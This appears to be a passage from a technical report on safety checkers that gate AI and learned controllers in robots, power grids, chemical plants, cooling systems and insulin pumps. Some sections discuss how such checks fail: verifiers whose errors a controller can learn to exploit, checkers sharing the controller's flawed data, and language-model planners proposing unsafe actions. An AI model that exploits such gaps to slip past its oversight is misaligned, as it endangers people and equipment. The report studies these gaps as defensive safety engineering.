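Besides keeping a robot out of a region, a rule can require that certain conditions hold before an action begins. These *preconditions* matter most when the action can't be undone. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, built a checker for them and tested it on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. A language model plans the rover's work. Two kinds of action are irreversible. Removing a module from a unit that is switched on ruins the connector, and handing over cargo locks it in place.

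The checker keeps its own table of facts, each marked true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial data and measurements can change an entry, so the base's inventory list and the language model's output have no effect on the table. If a measurement after an action is inconclusive, the entry goes back to undecided.

The rule depends on whether the action is reversible. The rover may try a reversible action as long as none of its preconditions is known to be false. If the inventory lists a spare on a shelf that turns out to be empty, the rover loses some time. For an irreversible action, every precondition must be known to be true. If any are undecided, the checker finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. This was usually one look at a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds.

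Removing a live module also requires permission from Earth, which the checker treats as a precondition. A reply takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds into the mission, the rover has to ask within the first 616.5 seconds. In one run the model proposed the request too late, and the checker ended the mission in a safe hold.

The proof shows that the table stays correct at every step. It is correct at the start. Each conclusive measurement writes a true value, and each inconclusive one resets the entry to undecided. The checker also rereads the equipment's status signals before every action, because those can change by themselves. The table is therefore still correct before an irreversible action, and if it lists every precondition as true, they all are. The proof assumes nothing about the planner, so it holds for any planner, including one that invents facts.

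Huang and colleagues tested the checker by corrupting every plan that contained an irreversible action, and separately by making every inventory entry false. In 21,000 simplified trials at various levels of corruption, the checker let no hazardous action through. A more permissive rule, which allowed any action not known to be impossible, let one run in about 7% of them. These trials assumed perfect sensing, so they tested only the checker's code and not the rover itself.

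In 58 detailed simulations, the checker withheld 23 irreversible actions whose preconditions were undecided. The language model had proposed 19 of them in normal operation, and the researchers had inserted the other four. No hazardous action occurred, but 58 clean runs alone are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a hazard rate as high as about one run in 20. In 36 runs under the permissive rule, the rover executed all 21 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, and eight were hazardous. Six of those were handovers onto a stand that already held something, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

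Requiring proof before irreversible actions raised the median run time on the nine harder missions from 801 seconds under the permissive rule to 991 seconds. Requiring proof before reversible actions as well raised it to 1,098 seconds and added no protection against irreversible mistakes.

### What the proof assumes about sensing

The guarantee depends on each measurement writing a true value. In the detailed simulations, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) were wrong. Serial plate readings were wrong 0.57% of the time, and the camera that checks whether the gripper is holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 readings.

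An error causes harm only if it hides the fact that a precondition is false. If a stand is occupied at one handover in ten, and the rover misses this 0.57% of the time, it makes a bad handover about once in 1,750 handovers. In the simplified trials, Huang and colleagues found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. The safety margin may be smaller in practice because each error in these trials was independent of the others. Low sunlight at the lunar pole could spoil every camera reading at once, but Huang and colleagues kept the sun at a fixed height.

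A second assumption is that someone has labeled the actions correctly. Picking items up and putting them down was labeled reversible, but it is reversible only when it works. The rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. Five runs with the checker failed because an item had come to rest out of reach. With cargo, this meant a failed delivery, but with a flask of acid, the same labels would have allowed a serious accident. A designer should therefore label an action by what happens when it goes wrong as well as by what it is meant to do.

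Conditions can also change after the checker has accepted an action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomised simulated trials of a system that checks actions in advance and then monitors them as they run. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but when conditions drifted during an action, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases. The comparison methods, which check only in advance, detected none of these changes. An action therefore needs either preconditions that stay true until it finishes or a way to stop partway through.

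### Preconditions and meaning

"The unit is switched off" is a good precondition because a voltage sensor can verify it. If someone tells a household robot to shred the old papers on a desk, the robot can check that the papers are on the desk, that they are in the right tray and that no fingers are near the blades. The main hazard is shredding a paper that still matters, such as a will. No sensor on the robot can measure whether a paper matters, because that depends on what it is for and who may need it.

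A language model can often guess correctly, and a designer may want to use that guess as an extra reason to refuse. The guess can't count as evidence for going ahead, because the same model may have proposed the shredding. Such models also aren't reliably cautious. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a set of tests for robot planners based on language models, in which the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks.

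One way round the problem is to do the same as with the permission from Earth. The designer adds the precondition "the owner has confirmed this document", so the owner judges the document and the checker only tests whether a confirmation arrived. This works for a few decisions a day, but an owner who gets fifty requests will start to confirm them without reading, and the precondition will then be met without giving any protection.

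### Does a quick verdict have to be a weak one?

In their survey, Wan and colleagues make a general claim that seems to count against every design in this section. They group verifiers by who or what gives the verdict. They then compare them on *availability*, meaning how few resources a verdict takes and how early and often it comes, and on *credibility*, meaning how much we can infer about the task from a good score.

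| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low | Closest to what the task is for |
| A written rule or proof | High, once the machine's state is known | Strong, where the rule and the model fit |
| A trained network | High | Depends on its training data |
| The controller's own signals | Highest | Indirect |

They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises, hence the phrase "no free checker". A safety check before each movement has to take little computation and produce its result early, so by this argument it should give little evidence about safety.

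The second row doesn't fit that conclusion well. A barrier condition takes microseconds to evaluate, and Wan and colleagues write that formal rules give the strongest guarantees in the survey where their assumptions hold. The mismatch arises because credibility is defined in terms of the task. A stopping-distance check gives strong evidence of whether the robot can stop before hitting a wall, which is its only purpose, but it doesn't test whether the robot will deliver the right parcel.

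The claim matters most for checks of task success. A checker usually has to judge from images whether a drawer is open or a table is clean, often before the job is finished. The survey reports that leading AI models used for such judgements have classed a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. One learned verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on generated video than on recordings of the same tasks. Signals from the controller itself are even weaker evidence of success, because a failure that resembles the controller's training data can score well.

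Even a narrow safety check is easy to compute only once the robot's state is known. Several of the rules in the survey use exact positions from a simulator, but on a real robot those positions would come from cameras and software. Some barrier functions are unverified neural networks, as in one of the survey's main examples, and these belong in the third row even though they are called barrier functions.

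Wan and colleagues note that a verifier's occasional errors average out when it only sorts recorded data, but not when a controller can learn to exploit them, as with the proxies described earlier. They found that the published error rates were measured on examples not chosen to fool the verifier. A learned network therefore needs more than a good score on such a test to serve as a checker.

### Which robot tasks meet the conditions

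| Task | Testable hazard | Check cheaper than search | Trustworthy evidence | Safe refusal | Tolerable error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm near people | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reliable presence sensors | Yes, unless it traps someone | Yes, with large distances |
| Mobile robot indoors | Yes | Yes | For mapped, solid obstacles | Yes, with a certified stop | Not shown |
| Walking robot | Yes, for balance | Yes, in a simple model | Only if the footing is known | Only while it can balance | Not shown |
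| Handling soft objects | Only as a force limit | Yes, for that limit | Often not | Often not after the lift | Not shown |
| Surgery | For forbidden zones, not for tissue damage | Yes, for zones | Better for bone than for soft tissue | Usually, for a short time | Not shown for learned controllers |
| Irreversible steps in a language model's plan | If engineers can list the preconditions | Yes | If a sensor can settle each one | Usually, by waiting | Simulation only |

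Fixed arms are ready for a learned controller now, and it doesn't have to supply a certificate. Having the controller supply one is more useful for a mobile robot in tight spaces, where searching for a safe stop takes seconds and the robot can wait that long.

The safety of a robot directed by a language model depends as much on where it works as on the model. In a warehouse or a lunar base, the robot can take perhaps a dozen irreversible actions, and the owner can list them, fit sensors to check their preconditions and decide who gives permission. A home has many more, such as throwing away a letter, washing a jumper too hot or letting the cat out, and nobody has a complete list of them.

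## Power grids, industrial plants and drug-delivery devices

Engineers who run power grids or chemical plants, unlike designers of household robots, have a list of what must not happen, and most of the items are numerical limits. A transmission line may carry only its rated power, and a reactor must stay below a certain pressure. For people with diabetes, the usual target is a blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Meters measure these quantities, so the checker needs no image software. It does need a model of how they will change after an action, and it needs a fallback because these processes often can't just stop.

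### Checking a grid for the next outage

Power in a grid spreads over every available path, so when a line fails, its share moves to the other lines almost at once and may overload them. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires all equipment to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator.

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 80 MW, connect three buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 sends 90 MW to customers at bus 2. The detour through bus 3 is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the detour 30 MW, both within the limit. But if the direct line fails, all 90 MW takes the detour and overloads it by 10 MW, so the checker rejects the schedule. With all three lines working, the triangle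 could carry 120 MW, but the outage rule limits it to 80 MW.

Larger grids need the same calculation for every pair of lines. In the usual linear approximation, when line k fails, a fixed share d of its flow f_k moves to line l, which then carries

f_l + d·f_k.

In the triangle, d is 1 for the detour, which gives 30 + 60 = 90 MW. The shares depend only on the network, so engineers can calculate them in advance. A grid with 186 lines has 34,410 pairs of one failed line and one remaining line, and each pair needs one multiplication and one addition. Outages that split the grid in two need a separate rule. For a more exact answer, software can remove each element in turn, solve the full power-flow equations and check for overloads. *GridMind* (2025), a language-model assistant for grid engineers, runs its outage studies this way.

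Finding a good schedule is much harder. A grid with 62 generators that can each be on or off has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations for a single hour, before anyone sets the generators' output.

The checker can calculate the flows itself, so the controller only needs to send the schedule. A certificate that also included a remedy for outages could allow more power through. Suppose the lines in the triangle can carry 90 MW for 15 minutes before they overheat, and a standby generator at bus 2 can add 1 MW a minute. The controller submits the 90 MW schedule with a plan to raise the output at bus 2 by 10 MW after any outage and lower it at bus 1 by the same amount. The checker confirms that this takes 10 minutes and reduces the flow to 80 MW. In a large grid, finding a remedy for every outage takes a search, but checking each one mainly takes another flow calculation.

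### Learned grid controllers behind a check

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) tests a learned controller with an outage check on a simulated grid of 118 substations. The controller relieves overloads by changing how lines connect inside a substation. When a line exceeds 90% of its capacity, a neural network ranks 2,030 possible switching actions, and a power-flow simulation tests them in that order. The controller carries out the first action that brings every line below 90%, or does nothing if none does.

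A second version adds the outage check. It takes the ten actions the network ranks highest, simulates each with each line out of service in turn, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. Testing all 2,030 actions this way would take about 375,000 simulations per decision, compared with about 1,850 for ten. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also uses a learned model to shorten the list, because screening every action online takes a lot of computation.

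The simulation covered 52 one-week scenarios, each run with 20 random seeds. Doing nothing scores 0, and avoiding a blackout in every week scores 80.

| Controller | Mean score | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 19 hours |
| Search through every action, no outage check | 37.9 | 3.5 days |
| Neural network, no outage check | 43.8 | 4.5 days |
| Neural network with outage check | 44.4 | 4.5 days |

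The outage check added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, since the standard deviation between seeds is more than 3 points. The check gives priority to actions that pass but doesn't block those that fail. If all ten actions fail, the controller falls back on the ordinary simulation and acts anyway. The check also leaves out one line whose loss always causes a blackout on this grid, so even a passing action doesn't satisfy the full N-1 rule. Hassouna and colleagues intend the system to advise human operators, who would make the final decision.

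A designer can also, in advance, remove actions that would make the grid fragile. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) considers a set of switching actions that leave the grid structurally able to survive any single outage. Such a set would exclude, for example, an action that makes half a substation depend on one line. This filtering takes no computation during operation, but it doesn't rule out overloads.

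Refusing a switching action leaves the grid as it was, which is safe only if the grid was already secure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a check that simulates each action one step ahead, on a simulated grid with a line forced out of service. The learned controller survived an average of 50 out of 200 steps without the check and 158 with it, but average peak loading with the check was still 14% above the limit. According to the paper's appendix, the system does nothing when the check refuses an action, and that cannot clear an overload the outage has already caused. The paper is a rough preprint and its descriptions of how the check works are contradictory, so the figures are only indicative.

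### Wrong ratings and shared data

The flow calculation can be only as accurate as the network data. Rafy (2026) built *TwinGridShield*, a checker for commands from language-model agents, and tested it on a 14-bus grid. It predicts the power flows after each command and rejects any command that would overload a line, split the grid or disconnect too many customers. The median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds. In 500 trials under simulated attack, the checker blocked all 421 unsafe commands. This mainly confirms that the code follows its own rule, because the checker's flow model also determined which commands counted as unsafe. The commands also came from a random generator, not a language model.

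Rafy then made the real line ratings 20% lower than the checker assumed, and the checker accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. In the triangle example, if the checker assumes a limit of 80 MW and the real limit is 64 MW, it accepts a 75 MW transfer that would overload the grid after an outage. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, the checker accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. A line's real capacity is lower on hot, still days because the air cools the wires less, so the designer should use the lowest plausible rating or measure the line's temperature.

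*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports that, in clean tests close to the voltage limit, a grid check wrongly accepted 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. However, a check that uses the same data as the controller gives no independent assurance if that data is wrong.

### Why fast stability is harder to certify

These checks all assume that the grid settles into new steady flows after an outage, but it may fail to settle even when those flows would be within every limit.

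Suppose a generator sends power to a large grid over two lines. The flow depends on δ, the angle by which the generator's rotor runs ahead of the grid:

P = P_max · sin δ.

Suppose a turbine drives the generator with a constant 95 MW, and P_max is 160 MW with both lines and 100 MW with one. With both lines, δ is 36°. With one line, a steady solution still exists, with 95 MW flowing at δ = 72°. The outage check passes if the remaining line is rated for at least 95 MW.

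But when the line fails, the rotor is still at 36°, where the remaining line carries only 59 MW. The turbine's other 36 MW accelerates the rotor. At 72° the forces balance, but the rotor is moving too fast to stop there. Between 72° and 108° the line carries more than 95 MW and slows the rotor. Beyond 108° it carries less than 95 MW again, and the rotor speeds up until the generator loses step with the grid. Without damping, the rotor gains more than four times as much energy on the way to 72° as the line can remove before 108°.

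Repeating the calculation for other outputs shows that the generator stays in step up to about 88 MW. A checker can apply that limit with one comparison, and grid operators do derive such limits from offline simulations. The limit is a standing certificate that is valid only for the network and equipment in the simulation.

A real grid has hundreds of generators, and many solar and wind plants connect through inverters whose behaviour depends on the manufacturer's software. The checker would have to simulate all of them in fine time steps for each outage, using models that may be wrong. A barrier function for the whole grid would have far too many state variables for the methods described earlier. A fallback would also have little time to act, because a generator can fall out of step with the grid within about a second. Automatic relays next to the equipment have to respond to that, whatever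 controls the schedule.

### The checkers that plants already have

Chemical plants have had simple automatic safeguards for decades. An interlock blocks a dangerous combination of actions, for example by keeping a furnace's fuel valve shut until a fan has cleared out any leftover gas. A safety instrumented system shuts down part of the plant when a measurement crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, so a fault in the ordinary control system should not disable it. The high-level switch at Buncefield had this role.

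A safety instrumented system checks the state of the plant, not each proposed action, so the controller doesn't have to submit anything to it. Engineers set the shutdown limit, or trip point, low enough to allow for further change in the plant's state while the valves close, as in the overflow condition. They also design the shutdown to suit the process. In a reactor that produces its own heat, for instance, the shutdown may need to cut the feed but keep the cooling on. A learned controller can work under this protection without any change to the safety system, much as it can drive a train under ETCS.

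A learned controller could still make an accident more likely by triggering the safety system too often. Engineers rate a safety system that rarely has to act by the probability that it fails when needed. For safety integrity level (SIL) 2, this probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 200 and the pressure reaches the trip point once every ten years, the system fails to stop the pressure rise about once in 2,000 years. If a learned controller pushes the pressure to the trip point once a month, the same system fails about once in 17 years. This indirect effect on safety makes a learned controller's status uncertain under ISO/IEC's technical report on AI.

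The remedy is to add another checker, with a stricter limit, between the controller and the plant. If the safety system trips at 10 bar, the checker might reject any setting predicted to take the pressure above 8 bar. If it passes one in a hundred of the bad settings, the safety system has to act about once every eight years instead of once a month, and the interval between failures rises to about 1,700 years. The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, so they shouldn't use the same pressure gauge.

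This protection covers only what engineers thought to measure. A controller rewarded for saving energy might run the plant at a temperature that is within every limit but slowly corrodes a pipe. Neither layer would react, so engineers need to inspect the plant more often after this kind of change in operating temperature.

### A distillation column under learned control

The best-known case of learned control in a chemical plant is a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a factory in Yokkaichi, Japan. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, called FKDPP. In March 2023, after FKDPP had controlled the column for almost a year, Yokogawa and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, announced that the factory would officially adopt it (Yokogawa, 2023). Hydrocarbon Engineering's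 *Yokogawa's AI is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant* mentions an earlier 35-day run.

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say that the AI cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, and avoided making products that failed to meet the specification. People had been turning the valves by hand because the column was difficult to automate. A later case study, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the AI as a normal part of operations at the plant.

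The case shows that a learned controller can run a real process for a long time and be worth keeping, but it isn't strong evidence about safety. To judge safety, a designer would also need to know the limits on the AI's commands and how often the plant's protection had to intervene. Even a year without a dangerous event would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate of up to three a year.

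### Learned control of cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system from Google and DeepMind that directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system received readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible settings would affect temperature and energy use. Among the settings that met its safety constraints, the system chose those with the lowest predicted energy use.

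The chosen settings then went through two separate checks. The first compared them with a list of constraints that the data centre's operators had written. In the second, the local control system at the data centre tested them against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and the plant would then return smoothly to its ordinary rules. The AI also discarded low-confidence actions, but that step can't be part of the guarantee.

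Gamble and Gao kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, energy efficiency went from 12% better than in the past to about 30% better in nine months. The local check only tests whether the AI's settings are within limits, and the AI submits no evidence with them.

DeepMind and Google then tested a similar approach in ordinary buildings with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the AI only recommended targets for the existing controllers to follow. It first removed the actions it classified as unsafe, and if no actions remained, handed control back to the building's normal sequence of operations. The buildings met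 their comfort limits about as often as before. The survey doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have combined learned predictions with ordinary optimisation, but a checker has to handle either kind of system.

By 2026 learned cooling control was in use in data centres that train AI models. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells such controllers, announced that its reinforcement-learning agents were setting coolant targets in live facilities and that the cloud provider CoreWeave would extend them across its liquid-cooled equipment. Ordinary controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent responds to the computers' power draw in under 10 seconds. Phaidra reports that this cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%.

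A fallback has less time to act with liquid cooling. Suppose a rack of computers produces 100 kW of heat and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. If the loop stops losing heat, the water warms by about 0.24 °C a second, or 10 °C in 42 seconds. Waiting for an operator would be too slow, but the computers can reduce their own power. This slows their work but rarely endangers anyone, so cooling is a relatively safe place to try a learned controller.

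### A dose check for insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. A checker can test each proposed dose u with one inequality:

G − e − S(I + u) ≥ L.

The symbols are:

- G, the glucose reading;
- e, an allowance for sensor error and delay;
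- S, the person's sensitivity, meaning how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose;
- I, the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act;
- L, the lowest acceptable glucose level.

Suppose the reading is 180 mg/dL, S is 40, one unit is still active and L is 90. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose. If the lag is 10 minutes and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, blood glucose is 20 mg/dL lower than the reading, so e is 20. The checker then accepts at most 0.75 units.

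The term I prevents doses from piling up. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so the reading hardly changes at first. Without I, the checker would accept 1.75 units now and roughly the same again five minutes later. After four doses, the person would have 7 units in their body, enough to lower glucose by 280 mg/dL from a reading of only 180. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) encountered this hazard in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, when they tested a conventional controller on 100 simulated patients with noisy sensors and pumps and large meals. The controller put the patients at high risk of low glucose. After they added a calculation of active insulin and an adaptive setting that changes how strongly the controller responds, the risk became low and the patients spent 86% of the time in the target range.

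No sensor measures I or S. The pump estimates I from its record of past doses, and S varies with exercise, illness and the time of day. If exercise raises S from 40 to 60 in the example above, the accepted dose of 0.75 units takes glucose down to 55 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. If the pump's tube kinks, the pump records insulin that never reached the body, so the checker overestimates I and rejects doses that the person needs.

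### Too much, too little and unannounced meals

Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within an hour or two. Without insulin, acids build up in the blood over several hours and lead to ketoacidosis. Both can be fatal, so *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial at 32 centres, tracked severe low glucose and ketoacidosis as measures of safety. Patients on automated delivery had 1.82 cases of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years, or about one every 55 years of use.

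The checker therefore has to add up the insulin missed across refusals and alert the person before the shortage becomes dangerous. When the glucose reading is missing rather than low, the usual fallback is a slow background rate that a doctor has set in advance. The fallback is used often. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a trial with 36 adults, the automated system was working 90.2% of the time, so something else had to set the dose for more than two hours a day.

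Meals are harder to deal with. Suppose someone with a reading of 120 mg/dL eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, each gram raises their glucose by 4 mg/dL, and S is still 40. The meal adds 240 mg/dL and needs 6 units of insulin. The checker would refuse a dose that large under the inequality above, so the person has to announce the meal and the checker has to add the expected rise. The announcement is the weakest evidence in the system because no sensor confirms it, yet the checker relies on it to allow the more dangerous dose. If the person eats only half the meal after receiving all 6 units, their glucose falls by 120 mg/dL, theoretically to zero.

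According to *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, a 2024 review, most approved systems still rely on meal announcements because insulin injected under the skin acts too slowly to catch up with a meal. A fully automatic system waits until glucose rises, which removes the risk of a false announcement but leaves glucose higher after eating. A controller could submit a series of rising readings as a certificate that a meal has begun, but the readings wouldn't show how much the person will eat.

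### Learned insulin controllers

*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to set insulin doses without being told about meals. A safety layer with two parts, "proactive guidance" and "reactive correction", is meant to keep those doses safe. In this report's terms, reactive correction is closer to minimal alteration than to a certificate.

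In two recent reviews, the trials in people used a more cautious design, a neural network that imitates an established dosing algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used a system called AIDANET for a week. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial that compared a neural network with the usual algorithm. The table also includes the trial with 36 adults, in which the automated system used a conventional algorithm.

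| Trial and treatment | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Six adults: neural network, no meal announcements | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Pilot comparison: neural network | 86.1% | 1.9% |
| Pilot comparison: usual algorithm | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| 36 adults: conventional automated system | 69% | 1.6% |
| 36 adults: pump and sensor without automation | 61% | 3.5% |

Only rows from the same trial are comparable, because the participants and their use of meal announcements differed between trials. In the pilot comparison, the network did about as well as the algorithm it imitated, using a sixth of the computation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a separate dose check.

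AIDANET's agreement with the original algorithm shows why such a check would be useful. In 99% of its small automatic doses, the network differed from the original by less than 0.0317 units. If it gives a dose every five minutes and always errs in the same direction, differences of that size add up to at most 0.38 units in an hour, or about 15 mg/dL for a person whose glucose falls 40 mg/dL per unit. But about three of the 288 doses a day fall in the remaining 1%, and the 99% figure puts no upper limit on their error. The network never differed from the original when glucose was already below 70 mg/dL, but a large dose at 120 can be just as harmful. The inequality would limit all of these doses, and it is small enough to run on the pump.

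In 2019 the FDA created a device category for insulin-dosing algorithms, called interoperable automated glycemic controllers. Developers must provide clinical data representative of the intended users, specify how well the connected sensor and pump must perform, and show that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact. These rules cover much of what the evidence and refusal conditions require, but they leave the choice of architecture to the developer. A dose check would support the safety argument but wouldn't replace the clinical data, because only testing in people can show whether the assumed insulin sensitivities are right.

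### Where a certificate would add something

| Condition | Steady grid flows | Fast grid stability | Plants and cooling | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable hazard | Yes | Yes, with a detailed model | Yes, for measured limits | Yes, as a predicted glucose level |
| Check cheaper than search | Yes | Only with limits worked out in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Trustworthy evidence | Yes, if ratings and network data are right | Partly, because equipment models may be wrong | Yes, with separate gauges | For glucose, but not for meals or sensitivity |
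| Safe refusal | Only if the grid is already secure | Rarely, because there is so little time | Usually, by a planned shutdown | For a few hours |
| Tolerable error rates | Not shown for learned controllers | Not shown | Yes, if the controller rarely triggers a shutdown | Small trials only |

Industrial plants are the easiest of these domains for a learned controller, and a certificate would add least there because the safety instrumented system already provides most of the protection. A new checker would only need to enforce tighter limits that keep the controller away from that system's trip points, as Google's local control system did for cooling.

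Grid operators already have the necessary check, because they test schedules against single outages whether a person or a program wrote them. A certificate becomes useful when the schedule depends on a remedy for each outage, because the controller can do the long search for remedies and the checker can test each one. Relays and limits from offline studies would still have to protect the grid in the first seconds after a fault.

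An insulin pump can calculate the safe dose from its own readings, so the controller's evidence adds little there too. Better sensing would help more, because a second sensor could confirm that the patient had eaten or that insulin had entered the body. Without that sensor, these things have to be assumed, since no certificate from the controller can prove them.
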